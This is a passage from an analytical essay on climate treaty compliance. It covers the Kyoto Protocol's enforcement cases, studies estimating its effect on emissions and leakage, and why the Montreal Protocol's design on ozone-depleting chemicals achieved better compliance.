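None of the eight cases led to the deduction of 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne. Cheap units are a large part of the reason. After the price of credits fell below $0.50, a country 100 million tonnes over its limit could have covered the excess for less than $50 million. Few governments would choose a public finding of non-compliance to save that amount. Canada, which did not want to buy units to comply, avoided the procedure by withdrawing. The record therefore does not show whether the deduction would have deterred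 a country that faced high costs and stayed in the treaty.

### What suspension achieved

Suspending a country's access to the trading mechanisms worked better, although it applied to less costly obligations. A draft decision issued by UNFCCC (2005) made access depend on meeting the rules for inventories and reports. A suspended country could regain access by correcting its accounts.

Greece and Bulgaria each took about seven months to do so. Bulgaria had a strong financial motive, because its 2005 emissions were 39 percentage points below its limit, which left it many allowances to sell. Croatia, whose emissions were slightly above its limit that year, held out for more than two years. This fits the idea that suspension works best on countries with allowances to sell. But Croatia also had more to lose by complying, since the branch was asking it to surrender allowances and not just to improve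 its procedures. Greece also acted as quickly as Bulgaria despite having no large surplus.

The review itself may deserve some of the credit. Greece had begun to reorganise its inventory before the branch took up the case, and Canada finished its registry without ever being suspended. A government that knows experts will publish a critical report has a reason to act before anyone threatens a penalty. In these cases, that effect cannot be separated from the fear of losing access to emissions trading, but countries did repair their accounts once the committee became involved, and even the one that fought the decision eventually accepted it.

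The branch also found Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine non-compliant, although all three had large surpluses of allowances to sell and Kallbekken and Hovi's argument suggests that buyers might have wanted to protect such sellers. But these cases were an easy test of the branch's willingness to act against sellers. So many other units were available that losing one seller for a few months would hardly have changed the price, and the sellers could return as soon as they had fixed their inventories. Kallbekken and Hovi's argument would apply more strongly if allowances were scarce.

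### Late reviews and a late warning

The committee depended on the expert teams, which were short of people and time. For the inventories due in 2010, the teams finished 18 of 38 reviews more than a year after the inventory deadline, and some ran more than five months past the one-year mark. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2011) attributes much of the delay to long exchanges with some of the governments under review, which means a country could slow its own review by arguing about it.

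Teams also differed in how they treated similar faults. An expert team had to decide whether an unresolved problem was serious enough to send to the committee, and it did not always explain its choice in its report. The enforcement branch proposed that teams list every problem in future reports, state whether it involved a mandatory rule, and give reasons for any decision not to refer it. Without those reasons, a suspended country could suspect that others with the same fault had escaped penalty. Some clear failures did go unpenalised for a long time. By October 2008 Luxembourg was nearly three years late with a report on its climate policies, and the committee had only expressed concern.

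The committee was also short of money. For 2010 and 2011 it sought €591,000 in voluntary contributions and received €142,401, from Belgium, Japan and Switzerland. It could not pay the travel costs of all its members, and in 2011 it had to delay its preliminary finding on Ukraine because too few of them could attend. Ukraine then asked to postpone the final decision because the officials who had to defend the country in Bonn were also due to host a review team at home that week. The branch voted on the request but did not reach the majorities needed to grant it.

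The facilitative branch was supposed to notice when a country was heading for a breach, before the commitment period ended. In 2011, its members were still debating what they could do with such information and which documents allowed them to act. That October, almost four years into the first commitment period, they observed from the review reports that Canada and Italy might have trouble meeting their commitments. They agreed to keep considering the matter at future meetings. Two months later, Canada gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

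## What Kyoto did to emissions

After Canada's withdrawal took effect in December 2012, 36 countries remained that had been subject to emission limits throughout the first commitment period. All of them formally met their limits. But a country can meet a generous limit without doing anything differently, and world emissions can grow even when a treaty reduces its members' emissions.

### Which countries met their limits

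*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final data on emissions and trading, which became available only at the end of 2015. It found that 27 of the 36 countries had kept their own emissions within their limits. The other nine exceeded theirs and needed the treaty's flexible rules to comply. The publisher's summary, *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), lists them as Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions that Kyoto capped.

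Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Shishlov and colleagues estimate how much the group gained from the post-Soviet surplus, from the rules on forests and land use, and from the absence of the United States and Canada. The table subtracts these gains one after another.

| Billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year | Change | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
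| Actual result | – | 2.4 |
| Without the post-Soviet surplus | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| Also without credit for forests and land use | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Also with the United States and Canada | −1.0 | −1.2 |

None of the three was as large as the margin, so the group would have complied even without the surplus. Without both the surplus and the forest credits, it would have fallen slightly short, but the Clean Development Mechanism was supplying about 0.3 billion tonnes of credits a year, enough to cover the shortfall. Credits could not have covered the shortfall in the last row, so governments would have had to make substantial further cuts to comply. Morel and Shishlov had already reached the same figure of 1.2 billion tonnes from earlier data, and put it at 6.4 per cent of the larger group's base-year emissions.

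American membership alone would not have forced deeper cuts. Morel and Shishlov calculate that the countries given limits at Kyoto, including the United States, had already met their joint target when they agreed to it in 1997. Their emissions then grew until 2007, but the recession cut emissions in developed countries by 1.5 billion tonnes in two years. The United States could have bought the allowances it needed from the surplus, and no country would have had to cut more than it actually did. By this reckoning, the generous limits for post-communist countries weakened the treaty more than the American refusal to join.

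Compliance also cost the European Union only up to 0.1 per cent of GDP, and Japan less, according to the publisher's summary. That was between a tenth and a quarter of what experts had estimated after the Kyoto conference. Michael Grubb, who edited the journal that published the study, calls full compliance "highly significant" and thinks it raises expectations that countries will honour the Paris Agreement. Given the size of the surplus, the low cost must be at least partly because the limits required few cuts, though cutting emissions may also have been easier than economists had feared.

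The second period had similar results. The EU and the UK emitted far less than their joint limit, while Norway and Switzerland again needed the flexible rules, according to a briefing by the campaign group Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat (2024).

### Comparing countries with and without limits

To estimate what Germany would have emitted without Kyoto, economists compare it with places that had no limits, but a simple comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose emissions are flat in rich countries and grow by 2 per cent a year in poorer ones, both before and after the treaty. Over seven years, emissions in the poorer countries rise by 15 per cent. The treaty has had no effect, but an economist who attributes the difference between the two groups to it will report a large cut.

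*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compares average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–07 for 40 countries that produced over 80 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Emissions grew by 4 per cent in countries with Kyoto limits and by 20 per cent in the others. Adjusting for growth in population and income removes about half of this difference and leaves an apparent cut of 7.7 per cent. But governments that expected their emissions to fall anyway had less to lose by accepting a limit, so some of this cut might have happened without the treaty.

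To get around this, Aichele and Felbermayr used an instrument, which is a variable that predicts which countries accepted limits but has no other connection with emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. Governments that favour multilateral treaties tended to join both the Court and Kyoto, and members of the Court were 44 percentage points more likely to have a Kyoto limit. Membership has no obvious effect on how much coal a country burns, so if emissions grew more slowly in member countries, the Kyoto limits are a likely reason. Using this instrument, along with the membership of nearby countries and past population growth, they estimate that the limits cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.

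The estimate is unreliable if Court membership is correlated with something else that affected emissions. The United States, China and India all stayed out of the Court, and China's emissions grew very fast in these years for reasons that had little to do with Kyoto. The estimate controls for economic growth and for China's special position. Excluding China altogether reduced the estimated cut to 5.4 per cent and weakened the statistical evidence for it.

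In *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015) doubt that membership of the International Criminal Court is a valid instrumental variable. When they used it with two other instruments on data from 170 countries, a standard test rejected the combination, although the test cannot show which of the three caused the rejection.

### Matching similar countries

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso used growth in income, population and emissions to estimate how likely each country was to accept an emissions limit. They then paired each country that had a limit with the most similar one that had none, and followed both groups from 1992 to 2009.

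In their full sample, countries with limits appeared to emit about 19 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Matching them with similar countries without limits reduced the estimate to 10 per cent. Weighting the matched countries according to their likelihood of accepting a limit reduced it to 7 per cent, which the authors consider the most reliable figure. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from comparing countries that were not alike, and a better comparison might reduce the estimate further.

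Matching can account only for differences that researchers measure. The paper acknowledges that rich countries tend to regulate pollution more strictly and might have made the same effort without Kyoto. Its graph of high-income countries gives this doubt some support. Average emissions in countries with and without limits moved together until the early 1990s and then diverged. The paper treats the earlier similarity as support for its method, but the split began several years before governments adopted the Protocol and about a decade before most of them ratified it.

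### Nevada as a stand-in for Portugal

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that the earlier findings came from differences in trends like the one in the example of rich and poorer countries. For each of 15 Western countries with limits, they built a synthetic control, which is a mix of places without limits, weighted to match the country's past emissions and economic record as closely as possible. If the country emits less than its synthetic control after ratification, the treaty may be the reason.

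They made one set of twins from countries without limits and another from US states. The states were rich, had emissions trends similar to those of countries with limits, and took no part in Kyoto's offset schemes. To judge whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, they repeated this for 19 places without limits. They counted a result as significant only if its gap was larger than all 19 others, after adjusting for how well each twin had fitted beforehand.

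The study found only one significant cut in nine years of data, in Belgium in 2005, equal to 12 per cent of the country's emissions at ratification. Finland, Norway and Spain emitted significantly more than their twins in at least four years each. Dating the treaty's effect from 1997 or from its entry into force hardly changed the results. The method can detect large changes. After the collapse of communism in Poland, the gap between the country and its higher-emitting twin had reached 42 per cent of Poland's 1989 emissions by 2000. The journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), likewise reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

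Some of the twins are implausible, however. Portugal's is Nevada alone, and Germany's is 82 per cent the District of Columbia and 18 per cent Ohio. Norway's is 71 per cent Nevada and 29 per cent Delaware. By 2010 Norway's emissions exceeded its twin's by an amount equal to 77 per cent of Norway's emissions at ratification. No climate treaty would have that effect, so the gap probably reflects events in Nevada and Delaware. Almer and Winkler say that removing those two states made little difference to their overall result.

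Small effects are also hard to detect with this method. Before ratification, the emissions of the twins made from US states typically differed from the real country's by 2 per cent for Japan and up to 12 per cent for France. Errors of that size could easily hide a 7 per cent cut. The study's results suggest that a large effect in Western countries is unlikely, but they cannot rule out a modest one.

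*The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019), by the economist Nada Maamoun, uses a version of the method that estimates a "No-Kyoto" path for many countries at once. She found that the countries that ratified emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without the treaty. In the Climate Foresight interview *Yes, it was a success*, she argues that studies of individual countries can miss Kyoto's effect because it was a collective agreement.

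Pooling countries makes a small effect easier to find because chance errors in different countries partly cancel out, but it does not remove an error that all the comparisons share. If rich countries had reasons other than Kyoto to emit less after 2000, such as domestic pressure for climate policy, a pooled estimate will include those cuts in Kyoto's effect. Pooling also cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Almer and Winkler's 15 countries emitted slightly more on average than their twins.

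### An estimate based on ratification

*International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) compares countries that had ratified Kyoto with those that had not yet done so, using data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020. Because countries ratified in different years, a standard comparison can give wrong results by using early ratifiers as the comparison group for later ones. The paper finds that carbon dioxide emissions were about 9 per cent lower after ratification, and that the Doha Amendment had no clear effect.

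The paper presents the 9 per cent as the effect of a pledge to reduce emissions, but most countries that ratified made no such pledge. It counts Fiji as having pledged from 1998 and China from 2002, though neither had a limit. If emissions fell in such countries after they ratified, the limits cannot have been the direct cause. Offset projects might explain some of the fall, or countries might have ratified when their emissions were slowing anyway. Measuring what the limits did would require a separate estimate for the fewer than forty countries that had them.

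The comparison group is also a problem because most countries had ratified by the end of 2004. The later comparisons therefore rely on a shrinking number of latecomers, the last of which was Afghanistan in 2013. The paper also says that every country ratified, but the United States did not. Its finding on the Doha Amendment is no more informative, because only 21 countries had accepted the amendment by December 2014, according to Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, and data ending in 2020 leave little time for an effect to appear.

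| Study | Compared with | Data end | Estimated effect on CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | Countries without limits, using the Court as an instrument | 2007 | −7% |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | Matched countries without limits | 2009 | −7% |
| Almer and Winkler | Artificial twins of single countries | 2010 | No lasting cut |
| Maamoun | A "No-Kyoto" path for the group | 2012 | −7% |
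| Nguyen and colleagues | Countries yet to ratify | 2020 | −9%, not specific to limits |

The three estimates of 7 per cent are not strong confirmation because the studies share a weakness. Each compares a mostly rich group of countries with a mostly poorer one, and none can easily separate Kyoto's effect from that of Europe's own interest in climate policy. Aichele and Felbermayr's data also end before the first commitment period began, so their result can reflect only cuts that governments made in advance. The evidence suggests that the limits reduced members' emissions by between zero and 7 per cent.

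The surplus of Russian and Ukrainian allowances does not rule out the upper end of that range. Countries above their limits could have bought those allowances, but many Western governments adopted climate policies instead, and some of those policies may have cut emissions that purchased allowances could have covered.

### Emissions that moved abroad

A cut at home does less for the climate if it leads to leakage, for instance because a factory moves to a country without a limit. Aichele and Felbermayr looked for this in carbon footprints. A country's footprint counts the emissions from making everything its residents consume or invest in, wherever the work took place:

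footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports

When a German household buys a Chinese washing machine, the emissions from making it count in China's inventory but in Germany's carbon footprint. Researchers traced such emissions through tables of what each industry buys from the others, which let them include the emissions from making the machine's steel and electronics. In 2007, the emissions from Switzerland's net imports equalled almost 156 per cent of its domestic emissions, while China's net exports accounted for 30 per cent of its domestic emissions.

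By these estimates, countries with Kyoto limits cut their domestic emissions by 7 per cent but did not reduce their footprints. Their net imports of emissions rose by about 17 percentage points relative to their domestic emissions. For example, a country that would have emitted 100 units at home and imported 10 without a limit would emit 93 and import 25 with one, raising its footprint from 110 to 118. If these estimates are right, leakage cancelled the entire benefit of the treaty's cuts.

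Leakage on that scale would be surprising. The study cites a simulation of carbon taxes in which 15 to 25 per cent of the cuts leaked abroad, although another model has a scenario with more than 100 per cent. China's entry into the World Trade Organization, at about the time most countries ratified Kyoto, could instead explain much of the rise in imports. The share of world emissions that came from making traded goods then rose from about 9 per cent in 2002 to 15 per cent in 2007. The study allows for growth in trade that affected all countries equally, but European imports from China may have grown especially fast for reasons unrelated to climate policy. The increase was still 16 points when China was left out of the sample, but this does not rule out an effect from Chinese trade, because other countries' footprints still included the goods they bought from China.

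The footprint also misses some of the leakage caused by lower world fuel prices, because some of the extra fuel is used for heating and driving rather than for making traded goods. But if Almer and Winkler are right that the limits hardly changed domestic emissions, the treaty could have caused little leakage, and the growth in imported emissions must have had other causes.

### World emissions

Annual world carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 33 per cent, or 7.2 billion tonnes, between 1995 and 2007, and about two-thirds of the increase came after 2002. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso put emissions at 31.3 billion tonnes in 2009, almost 40 per cent more than in 1990, even though 2009 was a recession year. Emissions have continued to rise since then.

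Emissions might have grown faster without the limits, so this rise does not prove that they failed. But even the more favourable estimates of Kyoto's effect are small beside it. The 36 countries emitted about 9 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year during the first period. If this was 7 per cent less than they would have emitted without the treaty, Kyoto prevented roughly 0.7 billion tonnes a year, before subtracting any leakage. China's annual carbon dioxide emissions grew by 2.3 billion tonnes between 1997 and 2005. Morel and Shishlov conclude that Kyoto covered too small a share of world emissions to stop their growth, and that a new agreement should make wider coverage its priority.

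### Inventories and carbon markets

Kyoto's defenders can accept that it had a small effect on emissions and still argue that its main achievement was building institutions. Maamoun takes this view, saying that governments now deal with climate change more directly than they would have without the Protocol. Any cuts these institutions brought about after 2012 would not appear in most of the studies above. Almer and Winkler point out that their method cannot detect an effect Kyoto had on every country, such as greater public awareness of climate change, because there would be no unaffected country for comparison.

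Morel and Shishlov put most weight on the systems for monitoring, reporting and checking emissions. They think governments need reliable figures to trust one another and recognise each other's policies. They describe Kyoto's binding character as "rather limited and virtual in practice", and doubt that negotiators should have spent so much time on legal obligations and on compliance tools that some countries barely used.

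The 1992 Framework Convention already required national emissions inventories, but Kyoto added to what countries had to report. According to the UNFCCC, Annex B countries had to supply annual figures on carbon gained and lost through changes in land use, as well as their other emissions. Kyoto also gave reviewers a way to act on bad accounts, and Greece and Bulgaria corrected theirs after losing access to emissions trading. A country without an emissions limit would have had no allowances to trade and less to lose from a suspension, so part of the improvement in reporting depended on the binding rules that Morel and Shishlov consider overrated.

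The European Union's emissions trading system is probably the treaty's most important legacy. Europe had proposed a carbon tax in 1992 but later dropped it because other rich countries would not adopt one. After Kyoto, it built a carbon market even though the United States had refused to ratify. The treaty gave European governments a common limit and a ready-made unit to trade, and European companies later did most of the trading in Kyoto allowances. Europe might have acted without the treaty, since it had wanted climate policy before Kyoto and kept its trading system after the Kyoto limits expired. But its retreat on the carbon tax suggests that wanting a policy was not enough, and that sharing a commitment with at least some other countries made it easier to go ahead.

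Countries can also carry bad institutions from one agreement into the next. The Paris Agreement's current offset rules resemble the Kyoto rules that gave credits to Indian wind farms developers would have built anyway. Maamoun counts the discovery of loopholes such as surplus allowances and leakage among Kyoto's benefits. But negotiators already knew about the surplus in 1997, and Barrett warned about leakage in 1998, years before most governments ratified the treaty.

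## Why the Montreal Protocol achieved compliance

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, has been far more successful than the Kyoto Protocol of ten years later. It restricts chemicals that destroy ozone, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam. The ozone layer filters out harmful ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. As with the climate, every country has a reason to leave protecting the ozone layer to others. Yet every country has joined the treaty, and Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, calls compliance nearly perfect.

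The Montreal and Kyoto protocols each grew out of a framework convention that set no limits. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) credits the ozone convention of 1985 with letting governments start talks before they agreed on the science. The climate convention of 1992 did much the same, so the reason for the protocols' different records must lie in the protocols themselves or in the problems they addressed.

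### Limits on production and consumption

The Montreal Protocol limits both what a country produces and what it consumes, while Kyoto limited what a country emitted. Montreal defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989).

The Montreal Protocol limits consumption of CFCs as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, imports 10 and exports 40 therefore consumes 70 tonnes. If the treaty limited only production, the country could close a factory and import the same chemical from a country outside the treaty. The consumption limit counts those imports, so moving production abroad would not help the country comply. Barrett argues that this reduces leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the treaty, and makes it less profitable to stay outside.

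From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. If 30 of the 40 exported tonnes went to non-members, its consumption would count as 100 tonnes instead of 70, so those exports would use up part of its limit. Governments later replaced this rule with a ban on such exports.

The treaty also sorts the chemicals into groups and sets a separate limit for each group, weighting every tonne by the damage it does to ozone. Barrett thinks Kyoto's single combined limit for all six gases saved money but weakened enforcement, and that governments could have controlled Kyoto's three industrial gases more effectively under a separate agreement modelled on Montreal.

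### Later deadlines and payments for poorer countries

Montreal set limits for developing countries from the start. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year had ten extra years to meet each deadline, but they had to reach the same end point as everyone else. This meant they had no permanent exemption of the kind the US Senate objected to before Kyoto.

The delay did not satisfy India and China, which at first stayed out. India worried about depending on rich countries for the new technology, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in poorer ones. If switching coolants costs a refrigerator factory an extra $2 million, the fund can pay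 that amount. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the fund. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control it. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme that the agencies carrying out the projects had submitted, because the plans were confusing and overlapped. DeSombre reports that this shocked the agencies and led them to coordinate better. The fund's secretariat later took on much of the checking and sent weak proposals back for revision.

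Contributions to the Montreal Protocol's fund, which covers the cost of converting factories, had reached $5 billion by November 2023. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism instead paid the market price of a credit, which for the waste gas HFC-23 was far more than the cost of cutting emissions. Covering only the cost leaves factories little reason to make extra waste gas. But it requires officials who can work out what a conversion costs, which is easier for a refrigerator factory than for an entire economy.

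### Permanent limits that governments could tighten

Montreal's limits have no end date. Kyoto's first limits lasted five years, much less than the 40 or 50 years a coal plant can run. Barrett argues that firms invest in new technology only if they expect the old one to stay unprofitable, and that a permanent limit assures them it will.

Barrett doubts that anyone would have believed Kyoto's negotiators if they had also made their limits permanent. If cheap clean energy had failed to appear, meeting a strict permanent limit would have cost more than it was worth, and governments would have stopped enforcing it. Montreal's parties could make permanent commitments because they set each deadline after examining how particular industries could replace particular chemicals. A panel of specialists, many from the companies and regulators concerned, advised them on refrigeration, foams, medical sprays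 and fire protection. When the panel identified a workable substitute, governments could schedule a phase-out, and chemical companies had a reason to look for the next substitute.

The parties can also tighten existing limits without asking each country to ratify the change. Under a procedure called adjustment, two-thirds of the parties can bring a deadline forward if they include a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. The decision binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Through adjustments, governments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

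Adding new chemicals still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By September 1999, 170 states had joined the Protocol and 136 had ratified the London amendment of 1990, but only 99 had ratified the Copenhagen amendment of 1992. The adjustment procedure avoided such delays. Kyoto had no similar procedure for emission limits, and its second set of limits took eight years to gain legal force.

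Strict limits also need some flexibility. In 1992 the parties set up a process to judge governments' requests to keep using a chemical where it was essential. According to DeSombre, the parties turned down a number of these requests.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

*Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, which provides the treaty's secretariat, sets out the trade rules. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members by 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them by 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those products from non-members. They could not subsidise exports of plants or equipment that would help a non-member make CFCs.

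Negotiators also considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts judged this impracticable because a customs officer can find out whether a refrigerator contains CFCs but cannot tell by looking at a circuit board which solvent cleaned it.

Two further clauses defined which countries the trade ban covered. A non-member that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it could go on trading, so the penalty fell on countries that refused to cut, whether or not they had signed. A member that had not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counted as a non-member for trade in that chemical. Without the second clause, a country could have joined to trade in CFCs and ignored every later amendment. Kyoto's members, by contrast, could decline a second round of limits without losing any trade.

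Barrett argues that the threat was credible because the ban also protected members from leakage. A member that had closed its CFC factories did not want foreign rivals to take its customers. He adds that the fund made the threat legitimate because it left developing countries no worse off for joining, so any penalty would fall on a country that had refused a fair offer.

Barrett writes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions. His point is that countries preferred joining to losing trade. The bans were more than a threat, however, because they had legal force from 1990, when many countries had yet to join.

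### How joining became the better choice

In the standard free-riding model, staying out becomes more attractive as others join. A ban on trade between members and outsiders can reverse this. Suppose that 100 identical countries are deciding whether to join, and that cutting CFCs costs each country 20 units more than it gains from its own cuts. Each country also gains 1 unit from trading CFCs and related products with each other country. Under the ban, a country that joins loses its trade with outsiders, and one that stays out loses its trade with members.

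| Other countries already in | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 + 89 = 109 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 + 59 = 79 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 + 39 = 59 | 60 |
| 99 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 99 |

A country does better outside the treaty until 60 others have joined, and better inside after that. Each new member then makes joining more worthwhile for the rest, until all 100 belong. At that point a country that left would save 20 and lose 99. Without the trade ban, joining would always leave a country 20 worse off, so none would join.

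The fund lowers the number of other members needed before a developing country gains by joining. If the fund pays the country's full cost of 20, that number is 50. Members also give up less trade by enforcing the ban as membership grows. With 60 members, each gives up trade with 40 outsiders, but with 99, each gives up trade with only one, so the last outsiders have the most reason to believe the ban will be enforced.

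The weakness of the arrangement is that nobody joining is also a stable outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what it expects enough others to do. Somebody therefore has to get enough countries to join that the rest want to follow.

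Montreal had an advantage here because its members made up most of the market from the start, even though most countries had not yet joined. The treaty could take effect only once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains in its account of Barrett's argument.

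The import ban's contribution is hard to measure. China and India joined soon after it began, which fits the tipping argument, but they also joined soon after governments agreed to create the fund. Either measure might have been enough on its own, or neither might have been.

### What the treaty achieved

Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Barrett points out that by 1998, 11 years after the Montreal negotiations, governments had already put in place most of the measures needed to protect the ozone layer. Kyoto's first commitment period, by contrast, was just beginning 11 years after its conference.

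The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2000, DeSombre could report only that the layer was deteriorating more slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment, by more than 200 scientists, found that action under the treaty was still helping it recover. Most of the layer should return to its 1980 condition by around mid-century, though the hole over Antarctica will probably take until about 2066.

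CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming, although that was not its purpose. Barrett cites a 2007 study by Guus Velders and colleagues, who estimated that Montreal had already reduced greenhouse-gas emissions by four times Kyoto's target. They accounted for the fact that ozone itself warms the planet, so protecting it offsets part of the gain. The comparison depends on how fast CFC use would have grown without controls, and consumers and some governments had begun turning away from CFC sprays before 1987. But even if the estimate is much too high, Montreal could still have reduced emissions by more than Kyoto, which may have fallen short of its target.

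In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to ozone. Barrett cites an estimate that this decision would help the climate about as much as the whole of Kyoto was supposed to. One reason is that it would also reduce emissions of HFC-23, a waste gas whose destruction earned many of the Kyoto credits.

Compliance was not perfect. By the mid-1990s smugglers were running a thriving black market in CFCs, and governments responded in 1997 with a system of import and export licences. The treaty's procedure for dealing with breaches is mild. A committee of ten member states examines the figures that countries report, names the countries that have missed a target, and helps them return to compliance. Countries can also report their own failures and ask for more time or assistance. Kyoto's enforcement branch had harsher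 penalties on paper, so the severity of penalties cannot explain why Montreal did better.

### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

Some scholars think that Montreal would have succeeded under almost any sensible design because the ozone problem was easy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quantified this view in a 2007 comparison of the two treaties, citing estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, he uses estimates of about $325 billion in American costs and about $12 billion in benefits, or less than four cents of benefit for each dollar spent.

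These forecasts depend on how many deaths the treaty prevents over many decades and on the value economists place on each life. But Sunstein's argument does not require accurate ozone figures, because even a tenth of the estimated benefits of acting alone would be more than six times the cost.

The industry was also unusually easy to regulate. According to the Stimson Center, one source counted only 15 manufacturers of the chemicals, and the United States accounted for about a third of world production and consumption. American companies first resisted controls. But Congress and regulators seemed likely to impose strict rules at home, and the companies did not want to compete with foreign producers free of those rules. DeSombre reports that DuPont, the largest American producer, and the industry's main lobby group both called for international limits during the negotiations. Some producers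 were also developing substitutes, so a worldwide phase-out would create customers for their new products, whereas coal companies have no comparable replacement to sell.

Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but argues that it is "only in hindsight that protecting the ozone layer appears easy". In 1987 no substitute was ready for many uses, and companies expected the alternatives to be expensive. In his view, the treaty helped to make them cheap by promising a large and permanent market to whoever developed them. DeSombre's history supports part of this. Switching to substitutes cost far less than many had predicted, and governments were able to shorten their deadlines repeatedly. But she also traces the first research on substitutes to American regulation that came before the treaty, so the treaty was not solely responsible for the technology.

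The two explanations partly answer different questions. Sunstein's figures explain why the United States wanted deep cuts and was willing to help pay for them elsewhere, but not why almost 200 countries made them. By his numbers, about $2.2 trillion of the American benefit depended on cuts in other countries, many of which had less to gain. DeSombre notes that protecting the atmosphere was a fairly low priority for developing countries. India and China did not join without a fund or a trade ban, so ozone was not an easy problem for everyone.

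The two explanations for the speed of the phase-out are much harder to separate, because cheap substitutes made strict deadlines acceptable and those deadlines encouraged companies to make substitutes cheaper. No one can test how quickly the same chemicals would have been phased out in the 1990s under a weaker treaty. The evidence does suggest that Montreal's design needed favourable conditions to work. Its trade ban covered a small number of products that customs officers could identify, and Barrett himself doubts that similar restrictions would work as well against countries that burn too much coal.

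### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, provided an unplanned test of whether anyone would notice cheating. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and they officially reported that they had. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, and concluded that new production was the likely cause.

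Global averages could not show where the emissions came from, so another group of scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. In 2019 they traced between 40 and 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, separately linked the emissions to illegal production and use in China. The Chinese government took action against some of the offenders, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

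The treaty's reporting system missed the breach because it relies on governments to declare their own production, and they cannot declare production at factories they do not know about or do not want to find. Scientists detected the breach because CFC-11 has no significant natural source and spreads through the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Even so, the first published warning came about five years after the increase began, and there were too few monitoring stations to locate the rest of the new emissions with confidence.

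The episode provides little evidence about the effect of punishment, since no member cut off trade with China. Publicity and Chinese law enforcement were enough to stop most of the emissions. That may have been easier because the offenders were small firms breaking Chinese law, and the government had little to gain from protecting them. Stopping the emissions would have been harder if the government had decided to cheat as a matter of policy.

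### Extending the treaty to HFCs

Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Kyoto had covered HFCs since 1997 but had not stopped their growth. Barrett reports that combined emissions of HFCs and Kyoto's two other industrial gases rose by 10 per cent in the industrialised countries between 1990 and 2006. In 2009 he proposed controlling HFCs through an amendment to Montreal or a separate treaty modelled on it.

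Governments chose the first option in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut their production and consumption of HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent in stages. Developed countries began in 2019 and must finish by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to finish the cuts. A smaller group that includes India starts in 2028 and finishes in 2047. Full implementation could avoid up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century.

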